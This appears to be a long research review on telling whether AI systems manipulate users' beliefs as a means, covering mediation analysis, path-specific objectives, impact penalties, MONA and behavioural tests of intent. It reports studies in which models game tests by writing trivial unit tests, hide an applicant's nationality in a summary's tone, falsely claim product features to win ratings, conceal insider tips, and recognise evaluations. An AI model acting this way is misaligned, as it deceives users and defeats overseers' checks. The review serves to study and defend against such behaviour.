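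A further assumption is that the points a user would generate after the plain wording, given a particular belief, are unrelated to what that user would believe after the alarming wording. Statisticians call this *cross-world independence*. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure it. According to *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024), statistical tests also miss violations that involve only what people would have done under the treatment they did not receive.

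Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how the assumption can fail even when the rest of the analysis looks sound. They imagine a gene that makes older people walk slowly if they don't have knee surgery, and lowers their quality of life through worse scarring if they do. Walking speed and quality of life share no hidden cause within either group, so the data don't reveal the problem. But the gene still links how fast a patient would have walked without surgery to their quality of life after it.

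Andrews and Didelez simulated this case. With a yes-or-no outcome and realistic settings, the errors were at most 0.04, though the largest relative error was almost 70 per cent of the true effect. With a continuous outcome, the errors reached about three standard deviations. An error of 0.04 would not change the verdict on chatbot 1, but it could easily make influence that is a weak means look like a side effect.

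### When one variable feeds two paths

Conversations create a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot's first message affects how attentive the user is afterwards, and that attention affects both what the user believes and how they rate the conversation. The path from attention through belief to the points is part of the mediated effect, but the path from attention through the rating is not. To calculate that effect, the analyst has to give each user the level of attention that would follow the alarming wording on one path and the plain wording on the other.

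Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, because it "changes its story" between paths. They prove that experiments cannot in general identify the effect along a chosen set of paths if there is some variable W, other than the action itself, for which

- a chosen path leads from the action to W,
- a chosen path leads from W to the outcome, and
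- a path that is not among those chosen also leads from W to the outcome.

If no variable meets all three conditions, experiments are sufficient, provided that each background factor directly affects only one variable. (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the result with a slip, so that the effect is unidentifiable when there is "no" such W.)

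Avin and colleagues illustrate the condition with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both medicines affect survival. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so experiments can't show what AZT would do if antibiotic use stayed as it was without AZT. In the example, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so experiments can answer the same question about painkillers.

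The attention problem is easiest to see with chatbot 4 and two invented populations, adapted from a pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof. Attentive users always become worried, make a booking and give a good rating, while inattentive users do none of these.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive after either wording | ⅓ | 0 |
| Attentive only after the alarming wording | ⅓ | ⅔ |
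| Attentive only after the plain wording | 0 | ⅓ |
| Attentive after neither | ⅓ | 0 |
| *Total attentive after the plain wording* | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| *Total attentive after the alarming wording* | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| **Mediated effect on chatbot 4's points** | **⅓** | **⅔** |

With the plain wording, chatbot 4 averages ⅓ of a point in both populations. If it kept that wording but users had the beliefs that the alarming wording produces, it would earn a point from every user who is attentive after at least one of the wordings. Those users make up ⅔ of population A and all of population B, so the mediated effect is ⅓ of a point in A and ⅔ in B.

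In either population, a randomised experiment would show ⅓ of users paying attention in one group and ⅔ in the other. Experiments that also fixed users' attention or beliefs would not tell the populations apart either, because they differ only in who would respond to both wordings. Taking the belief away instead of supplying it makes the problem worse, because the change of belief then contributes nothing in population A but lowers the chatbot's score by ⅓ of a point in population B, since different users would book and rate.

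The difficulty depends on how the points combine. Chatbot 3 adds half a point for a booking to half a point for a rating, so calculating its average total requires only the average of each part. Its mediated effect is 1/6 in both populations. The condition rules out an answer that works for every model with a given diagram, but there may still be an answer when the rule for awarding points is known.

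Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects they want to use in training beyond a single step, because the state after the first step is a recanting witness. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) treats the general case of repeated actions and many mediators, where the same conflict can arise at any intermediate variable. In a chatbot conversation, which usually has more than one message, these variables could be the user's attention, trust or mood after every turn.

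### Ways round the problem

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) considers a narrower effect, the one that runs through the mediator alone, with the witness held at the value it would have without the treatment. If the witness is unmeasured, other variables may serve as proxies for it. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four strategies that use proxies in this way and also allow for other unmeasured common causes. For a chatbot, the speed of a user's replies might be a proxy for attention. But in populations A and B the wording changes belief only by changing attention, so the narrower effect is zero. A company that reported this zero as "the effect through belief" would make a means look like a side effect.

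In a simulation, a researcher can show the same user both wordings with background factors held fixed. Farquhar and colleagues note that simulated environments can justify independence assumptions that real ones may not. But the simulator still has to model users correctly, and experiments on real people cannot check the part that matters here, because simulators based on populations A and B would both fit every such experiment.

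Another possibility is to assume more about people. If the alarming wording never makes anyone less attentive, population B is impossible and the mediated effect must be ⅓. Andrews and Didelez discuss related assumptions, such as linear effects or a ranking of people that no treatment changes. Carey points to Carroll and colleagues, who in 2022 inferred users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour to estimate what they would have clicked on with different opinions. Nabi and Benkeser suggest looking for a *susceptibility marker*, a characteristic that shows beforehand who would respond. For the health chatbot, everyone with the marker would have to believe the alarming wording, and nobody without it could believe either wording. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers are plausible in most settings, and a trait that predicts belief perfectly does seem unlikely.

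Bounds require weaker assumptions. If the analyst knows only that ⅓ of users are attentive after the plain wording and ⅔ after the alarming wording, chatbot 4's mediated effect must be between ⅓ and ⅔. The exact size is uncertain, but the range excludes zero, which may be all a regulator needs to know. Bounds are often less helpful in practice. In one of Andrews and Didelez's simulated cases, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566.

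*Interventional effects* change the quantity being estimated. Instead of the belief that a particular user would have had, each user gets one drawn at random from the beliefs that the other wording produces. This avoids cross-world independence, but Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, shows that the result can differ from zero even when no individual has any mediated effect. Suppose that half of users believe only the alarming wording but never book, and the other half never believe either wording but would book if they did. The alarming wording then produces no bookings. Random draws, however, would give the belief to half of the second group, who would then book. They are a quarter of all users, so the interventional effect is 0.25. An analyst who relied on it would wrongly call the belief a means of getting bookings.

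*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2022) develops an alternative that avoids this error. It replaces the recanting witness with a random "twin" on one of the two paths, and the resulting effect is zero whenever the path has no effect on any individual. In both populations A and B, the recanting-twin effect through attention and belief is 2/9, which correctly shows a gain but understates its size.

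The sign can also be wrong. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of effect in 320 simulated settings where a path could raise the outcome for some people and lower it for others. Depending on the scenario, the two effects differed in sign in 5 to 43 per cent of settings, and gave different answers about which paths mattered most in 15 to 56 per cent. The results depended heavily on the correlation between a person's two possible values of the witness, which no one can observe.

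Developers could also test a message's claim and style separately. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, define mediation through components of a treatment that a future trial could vary separately. For the health chatbots, one message could make the frightening claim in a flat style, and another could be vivid without the claim. If the claim affects points only through belief, and the style affects them only in other ways, chatbot 1 would gain points from the first message and chatbot 2 from the second. This is probably the most practical option, because rewriting a message is much easier than resetting a user. It works less well if a vivid style also holds attention and so makes the claim more convincing.

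Finally, an experimenter can change the belief directly, like the nurse who persuades every user that the symptom is harmless. Pearl calls the alarming wording's remaining advantage a *controlled direct effect*. It requires no cross-world assumption, but it depends on which belief the nurse instils. For chatbot 4 and the original mix of users, the advantage is 0.4 if everyone is calm and zero if everyone is worried. Weighting these by the 80 per cent who are calm and the 20 per cent who are worried after the plain wording gives the natural direct effect, 0.32, but this step again assumes cross-world independence. The nurse must also change nothing except the belief, and a user who has just received kind attention might well give the chatbot a better rating.

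### A gain is not a reason

Suppose an analyst overcomes all these difficulties and establishes that chatbot 1's mediated effect is 0.4. The extra bookings then came from the influence on belief, but chatbot 1 may not have used the alarming wording because of those bookings.

Knowing an action's effects is not enough to tell which of them were intended. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring purposes. For example, playing sport makes people lose weight, become fit, live longer and win medals, but someone who knew all these effects exactly would still not know which of them a particular athlete was training for.

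Chatbot 1 might have picked up its alarming style from health websites in its training data, and it might write the same way even if bookings earned it nothing. The mediated effect would still be 0.4, because the calculation uses only the wording, the users' responses and the payment rule. The causal definitions of intent treat the gain as the system's reason for its wording because they assume that the system chooses whatever raises its objective. Measurements of users cannot establish whether a trained chatbot does this.

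## What happens when a system is trained not to use influence as a means?

Developers can change what a chatbot's training rewards even if they don't know why it uses alarming wording. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed rewarding a system only for gains that don't come through changes to a protected part of the world, such as users' beliefs or preferences. The system then gets no reward for influencing that part, so any influence that remains is a side effect, though quite a lot could remain in their simulations.

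### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world a *delicate state* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. The reward may be hard to write because designers have no ethical way to rank the state's possible values, as with political views, or because people don't trust them to describe the ranking. The law may also forbid the reward, for example if it would encourage a trading system to move a market price. If the state is the software that calculates the reward, a system that altered the software might also escape the penalty for doing so.

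Leaving the delicate state out of the reward is not enough, because a system can still gain through it, as chatbot 1 does. A *path-specific objective* deals with this by changing how the designers calculate the points. They choose a default action d, estimate the value that the delicate state Z would have had after it, and score every action a as if Z had that value:

score of a = E[U(a; Z←d)].

This training target differs only by a constant from the direct effect in mediation analysis. In the causal diagram, the change removes every path that runs from the decision through Z to utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

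The table shows the scores if the designers treat belief as delicate and the plain wording as the default.

| | Plain wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 (bookings) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chatbot 2 (good ratings) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot 3 (half for each) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Chatbot 1 now scores the same with or without the alarming wording, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the chatbot had already picked up the habit from health websites, it might keep it. Chatbot 2 goes on as before. Chatbot 3 now gains only from the ratings, but that is enough to make the alarming wording the better choice. It worries as many users as before, even though the belief is now a side effect rather than a means.

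Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the substitute value. For the health chatbots, they would work as follows.

| Method | Belief used to calculate the score | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | What the user would have believed if a trusted policy had run the conversation | A good simulation of users |
| Baseline state | What a rule about the natural course of such beliefs predicts | Knowledge of how beliefs change by themselves |
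| Fixed state | What the user believes now | A record of the belief, and little expected change |

They consider the baseline policy the most principled method and the other two rougher alternatives. In all three, the substitute value must not depend on the system's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to change the state returns. The value doesn't have to be accurate to remove that incentive, which helps because experiments generally cannot identify the true value over several steps. An inaccurate value may lead the system to choose badly, but the system still gains nothing by changing the state.

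### Two simulations

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no points in itself but clears the path.

A standard agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person will stay where they are now. While someone is standing on the short path, taking it scores nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by giving the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then averaged 1.43 points. On a fuller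 score that deducts 11 points for a push, it averaged 0.9 and the standard agent averaged −1. A chatbot with this kind of objective could likewise accept a booking from someone who arrived worried, but would gain nothing by causing the worry.

The method works well here because pushing people has no other use. A recommender is a harder case, since showing people what they like can change what they like. For the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues adapted a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommenders were small neural networks that earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. This selection favoured recommenders whose users had become more predictable.

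The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a service could fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then calculated the selection score with substitute preferences: the users' original ones, those that random recommendations would have produced, or those predicted by a rule under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more attractive at every step.

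Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, and the baseline policy did marginally better than the others. Accuracy hardly suffered, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often, so a recommender in this simulation can't do its job well without changing its users' preferences.

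### Safety then depends on stability

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. If a website makes people type a set phrase before deleting a project, accidental deletions become unlikely, but an intruder can still type the phrase. The project is stable but manipulable, which is the kind of state a path-specific objective suits.

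One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, as Chatbot 2's side effect does for the belief about the symptom. Proving stability is much harder, because any state that someone could manipulate on purpose would also suffer if a system happened to take the same actions for another reason. Stability therefore depends on what a system is likely to do, and comes in degrees. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already meet influences from many directions. They add that this could fail if the content that most interests someone with a particular outlook is also the content that radicalises them.

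That example draws on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), which points out that a system may systematically move a state correlated with its utility even without an incentive to do so. The paper describes a mobile game whose software chooses opponents for new players and earns points when the players buy equipment. Beginners know that a longsword and a flashier, more expensive weapon are equally good. But a beginner who loses to an expert with the flashy weapon starts to overrate it and buys it. To prevent this, the designers reward the software for the purchases it predicts beginners would make if their opinion of the weapons had not changed.

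This works if the flashy weapon is also a sword, because either match teaches the beginner the same thing about fighting. It may not work if the flashy weapon is a mace. A beginner who watches an expert use a mace comes to overrate it and also learns how to use it, so nobody in the software's data has one change without the other. The changed opinion and the new knowledge therefore explain the extra spending equally well. If the software attributes the spending to the knowledge, resetting the opinion doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching beginners against experts with maces.

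More data may not solve the problem, because the few people who learn about maces without overrating them could be unusual, like an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The software would then choose opponents for everyone based on how the artist behaved.

In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers behind the incentive definitions agreed that a variable without a control incentive is not necessarily safe. The researchers had added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish such incentives from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because a system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. He seems to be right about systems that learn to predict their rewards from data, because the beginner's changed opinion still produces the sales in the world even though the designers' diagram has no path through it.

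Another comment on the post describes a case where the method does help. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click on. Users click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but those who do come to like pandas and click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore average 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts average just under 1. If the recommender scores posts by users' original opinions, the panda posts average only about 0.66, so it shows cats. This prevents the change of taste but gets about half as many clicks. The same commenter doubted that a real service could model each user's original opinions accurately, because it has to pool click data from people its posts have already influenced.

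### Penalising the change itself

An *impact penalty* discourages side effects directly by deducting points in proportion to how far the delicate state moves from a baseline the designers choose. Suppose chatbot 2 loses λ points for every user whose belief differs from what the plain wording would have produced. The alarming wording then averages 0.6 − 0.4λ and the plain wording averages 0.2, so the chatbot switches to the plain wording if λ is above 1. If it could also use the friendly wording, which averages 0.59 and leaves beliefs unchanged, any λ above 0.025 would be enough to make it drop the alarming wording. The size of the penalty needed therefore depends on whether a harmless alternative is available.

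Other penalties cover changes to the world in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them. Relative reachability discourages actions that put desirable states out of an agent's reach. Attainable utility preservation discourages actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The paper extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the penalty's weight while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often the system violates its limits.

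A drawback, Carey points out, is that once points depend on the delicate state, the system has an instrumental control incentive to keep that state near its baseline. For example, the designers might use each user's belief before the conversation as the baseline. If a user then became worried during the conversation because the symptom got worse, chatbot 2 would gain by talking them out of that worry, so the penalty would give it a reason to influence the beliefs that the designers wanted to protect.

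Which remedy is better depends on whether the designers want to prevent all change or only manipulation. Carey contrasts two kinds of change in a recommender's users. Some users discover new interests, which may be welcome as long as the recommender did not manipulate them into it. A path-specific objective allows this. Others drift towards political extremism because of what politically motivated people post, and the designers may want the recommender to counter this by suppressing those posts. An impact penalty gives the recommender a reason to do so, but a path-specific objective does not. However, with an impact penalty the designers have to decide which political views are an acceptable baseline, and a large part of the case for path-specific objectives was that they avoid such decisions.

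Both remedies may require knowing what a user would have been like under a different policy. Carey notes that an impact penalty can avoid this by comparing the spread of users' beliefs under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. Such a penalty would miss changes in individual users that cancel out across the group.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to choose a baseline without deciding which preferences are good. They defined *natural preference shifts* as those that would occur if users saw random recommendations, an approximation to having no recommender. They trained a model to predict these shifts from records of what users had seen and chosen. This required no direct data on preferences, but they had to make an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

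They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The table shows total engagement for recommenders that considered only the next choice ("short-term") or future choices as well ("long-term"). Each row shows the result of evaluating the chosen items by a different set of preferences. The penalised recommenders tried to maximise the sum of all three totals.

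| Preferences used to evaluate the items | Short-term | Long-term | Short-term, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user actually developed | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those after natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender did very well when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but worse than nothing when judged by the original ones. The penalty reversed this but reduced actual engagement by about 30 per cent. The ordinary short-term recommender moved preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, though much less, even though it ignored future engagement. This is further evidence that recommenders can change people without gaining from it.

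The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender only on their learned model of users, raising the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate preferences, and they warn that real users are more complicated. Their baseline is also deliberately cautious, so it penalises some changes that users might welcome.

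### Language models

These simulations date from 2022 and involved no language models. The closest later method is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. Under MONA, each action earns credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. The researchers prove that an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards, and that a MONA agent does not. They describe the recommender that scores posts by users' original opinions as a special case of their method.

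In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, however easy, and for code that passed. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests, and its code then did badly on a separate set of better tests. Training with MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's success, so it no longer reinforced easy tests as a means to a high score. The model earned fewer points, but its code did better on the separate tests.

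In another experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this, but the model did it again when the approval for each summary came from running a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision. The overseer's approval, like the substitute value in a path-specific objective, must not depend on what the action actually causes.

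MONA cannot prevent influence that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. MONA would also not change Chatbot 1's behavior if a booking counted towards the reward for the message that produced it. A model trained with MONA could still manipulate people for reasons it acquired outside this training.

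Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address influence within a single conversation. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. A chatbot can then earn a better rating by making people too optimistic about the outcome. Liang and colleagues instead showed the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

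Small Llama models were trained as shopping assistants, with a larger Llama model playing the customers and simulating the outcomes. When the assistants were trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases to customers fell below zero. In one case, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. When the assistants were trained with simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and real value rose. A study with human participants also found that hindsight improved both.

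This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but it does not stop the assistant from using influence as a means. It still gains by changing what customers believe if this leads them to buy something that suits them, much as the mathematics tutor gains by teaching. Hindsight could also make the objective take a side effect into account. If chatbot 2's users rated it after a doctor had told them the symptom was harmless, those who had worried for nothing might well rate it lower.

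The two approaches conflict over whether training should use outcomes. Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see outcomes, at least in simulation. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes encourages manipulation over several steps, and that future highly capable systems would be safer if trained on an overseer's forecasts instead. For a chatbot that gives one piece of shopping advice, hindsight seems better because the main danger is a misleading answer. The objection in *MONA* is stronger for an agent that acts over many steps and can influence how people judge the outcome.

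In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to exclude the consequences of a system's own outputs from its training. Their system would estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. It could predict how people would react to its answers, but no answer would be rewarded for the reaction it caused. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They do not support either claim with measurements, and they give only a list of requirements for preparing the data,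 which is an essential stage.

Accurate predictions can still have side effects, and some cause the events they predict. A forecast of a bank run, for example, could start one. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to separate software around the predictor. When several forecasts would each come true if published, this software chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit. It also uses the predictor to estimate how much giving an answer, rather than none, would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This check covers harmful side effects as well as harmful means, but only if the predictor foresees them.

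## Can tests on a trained model show which influences were its reasons?

A developer can investigate why a trained chatbot uses alarming wording by changing the situation and watching what it does. If the chatbot worries people in order to get bookings, it should stop using that wording when they would certainly worry anyway. Ward and colleagues turned this idea into a definition of intention that an investigator can apply without knowing the system's utility. The definition works well for an ideal agent, but language models are not ideal agents, so researchers also look for evidence inside the models and in their written reasoning.

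### Guaranteeing the outcome

The definition treats a system as a *policy oracle*, which is a rule that gives the system's policy for every possible intervention on its environment. Let Γ(M) be the policy π that the system follows in the ordinary situation M. Let Γ(M; Y←π) be its policy when the outcomes in a set Y will occur exactly as π would have produced them, whatever the system does. The system *behaviourally intends* an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set Y, with nothing superfluous in it, for which

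Γ(M; Y←π) ≠ Γ(M).

As in the belief-based definition, each outcome comes with a list of settings in which to fix it. But here the investigator only observes whether the system changes its behaviour, rather than calculating whether another policy would do as well in the agent's own model.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions:

1. The system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises its expected utility under every intervention.
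2. The system follows π instead of the alternative policy ρ only if π gives strictly higher utility.

To see why, suppose the system switches from π to ρ when the outcomes in Y are guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't change the utility of π, which produces those outcomes anyway. Since the system is still optimal, ρ must now do at least as well as π, which is the inequality in the belief-based definition. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If ρ does strictly better, an optimal system must stop following π. If the two policies tie, an optimal system could follow either, and only the second condition makes it switch.

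### Demonstrations on a game and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin. On the original levels, both agents would have run to the right and finished at the coin.

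The other demonstrations used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In one, a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

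In another case, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but continued if the user had suggested an apple. In a variation, the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first, then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Under the definition, getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended means. These are single exchanges, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way.

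In the last demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a text that contained dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user named the subject and claimed to know about it already, GPT-4 refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the response, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user that knowledge, which is doubtful.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings of this case. The first is that the verdict is wrong because GPT-4 may not have connected the text with its subject until the user named it, just as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. The second is that GPT-4 had understood the text and the extra sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case the original translation might have been intentional.

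The test is still weak on the second reading. The theorem assumes that the system's utility stays the same while its situation changes, so if the sentence altered what GPT-4 was pursuing, the refusal is poor evidence of what it had been pursuing before. In a better control, the user would name the subject without claiming to know about it. If GPT-4 refused then too, the user's existing knowledge would not explain the change.

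### Testing the health chatbots

A tester could tell each chatbot that the user already believes the symptom is dangerous. That user will book after either wording, so chatbot 1 no longer gains from alarming wording and should return to plain wording. Chatbot 2 should continue as before, because its ratings do not depend on that belief.

The table adds two other guarantees. It also includes a chatbot that uses alarming wording out of habit, whatever the situation.

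| What the tester tells the chatbot | Chatbot 1 (bookings) | Chatbot 2 (good ratings) | Chatbot with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | alarming | alarming | alarming |
| The user already believes the symptom is dangerous | plain | alarming | alarming |
| The user has already booked | plain | alarming | alarming |
| The user has already given a good rating | alarming | plain | alarming |

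Guaranteeing the belief is enough to tell chatbots 1 and 2 apart, which no measurement of their users could do. Guaranteeing the rating also tells chatbot 2 apart from the chatbot with a fixed habit.

However, the prediction for chatbot 1 depends entirely on the theorem's second condition. When the belief is guaranteed, both wordings earn one booking per user, so the chatbot would lose nothing by keeping the alarming one. A tester could break the tie by telling it that using the alarming wording now reduces its score by a hundredth of a point. The plain wording would then earn 1 and the alarming wording 0.99, so an optimal chatbot would have to switch.

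Guaranteeing one outcome at a time can also miss a reason. Chatbot 3, which earns points for both bookings and good ratings, would keep its alarming wording if the tester guaranteed only the belief or only the rating. The tester would have to guarantee both to remove the chatbot's reason for using it. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every relevant set of outcomes is infeasible. Ten possible outcomes give 1,023 sets to try.

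### What can spoil the result

The added sentence may change more than the outcome. Saying that the user thinks the symptom is dangerous also suggests that the user is anxious, and developers often train chatbots to be gentle with anxious people. Chatbot 2 might then switch to plain wording to be gentle, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had been trying to worry people. To check, the tester could describe a user who is equally anxious about something else, such as a job interview.

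The chatbot may also treat the sentence as part of a story. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to abandon this identity. But asking Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked in the more far-fetched scenarios of MASK, an honesty test. They suggest that some prompts change what a model believes, while others only lead it to play a character. The tester needs to change the model's beliefs, but the prompt may only lead to roleplay.

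Another problem is that the behavioural test assumes the tester and the system share a causal model. The tester's variables may not correspond to anything in the system, since a chatbot can persuade people without modelling their beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that open-ended persuasion experiments cannot distinguish a model that reasons about its listener's mind from one that relies on memorised rhetoric.

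Smith, Chughtai and Nanda make a similar distinction using a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. They raise the same doubt about the loan model from the MONA experiments. The model might have planned to hide applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries, or training might have left it with a reflex to describe some nationalities more critically.

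Even when the tester changes the right thing, phrasing can affect the answer. The recent experiment most similar to this test is in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). In it, a trading program called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Alpha must then say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, the manager receiving the answer knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already heard about the tip, so denying it cannot mislead her.

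Shkolnikov measured how strongly two models favoured each answer before an answer was selected, because the random choice of words in a single reply sometimes produces the answer a model ranks lower. When the manager did not know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. But the differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions and only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones, so a tester who used a single phrasing could have reported a large effect or almost none.

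The models did not consistently pursue the objective in their prompt, either. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the profits. The preference also rose by 3 points when concealment forfeited them, although a system pursuing profit should have become more honest. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points in the same two conditions. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below the required standard.

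Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use. Larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the author's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often suggested an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. Asking the question may have aroused suspicion. Still, a chatbot that detects a test could use plain wording only for that reason, and the tester could not easily tell.

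### Editing what the model represents about the user

Some of these problems come from using a sentence to change the situation. A tester with access to the model can instead leave the conversation as it is and edit the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If chatbot 1's activations represent whether the user is worried, the tester could shift them towards "already worried" and see whether the chatbot stops using alarming wording.

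Judging finished replies is a poor alternative. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) induced ten kinds of covert agenda in language models and trained classifiers to detect them from the text. When an agenda appeared in an unfamiliar context, the classifiers' scores for several kinds fell below 0.15 out of a perfect 1.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to read and rewrite what a model infers about its user. The researchers compressed a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers and injected these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user the same way the first did.

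In Llama-3.1-8B, edits based on the 128 numbers changed the answers about the user in 78 per cent of cases. Similar edits based on the full activations changed them in 21 per cent, and random changes of the same size in 13 per cent. Edits that changed what the model inferred about a user's intentions also changed how often it refused the same requests.

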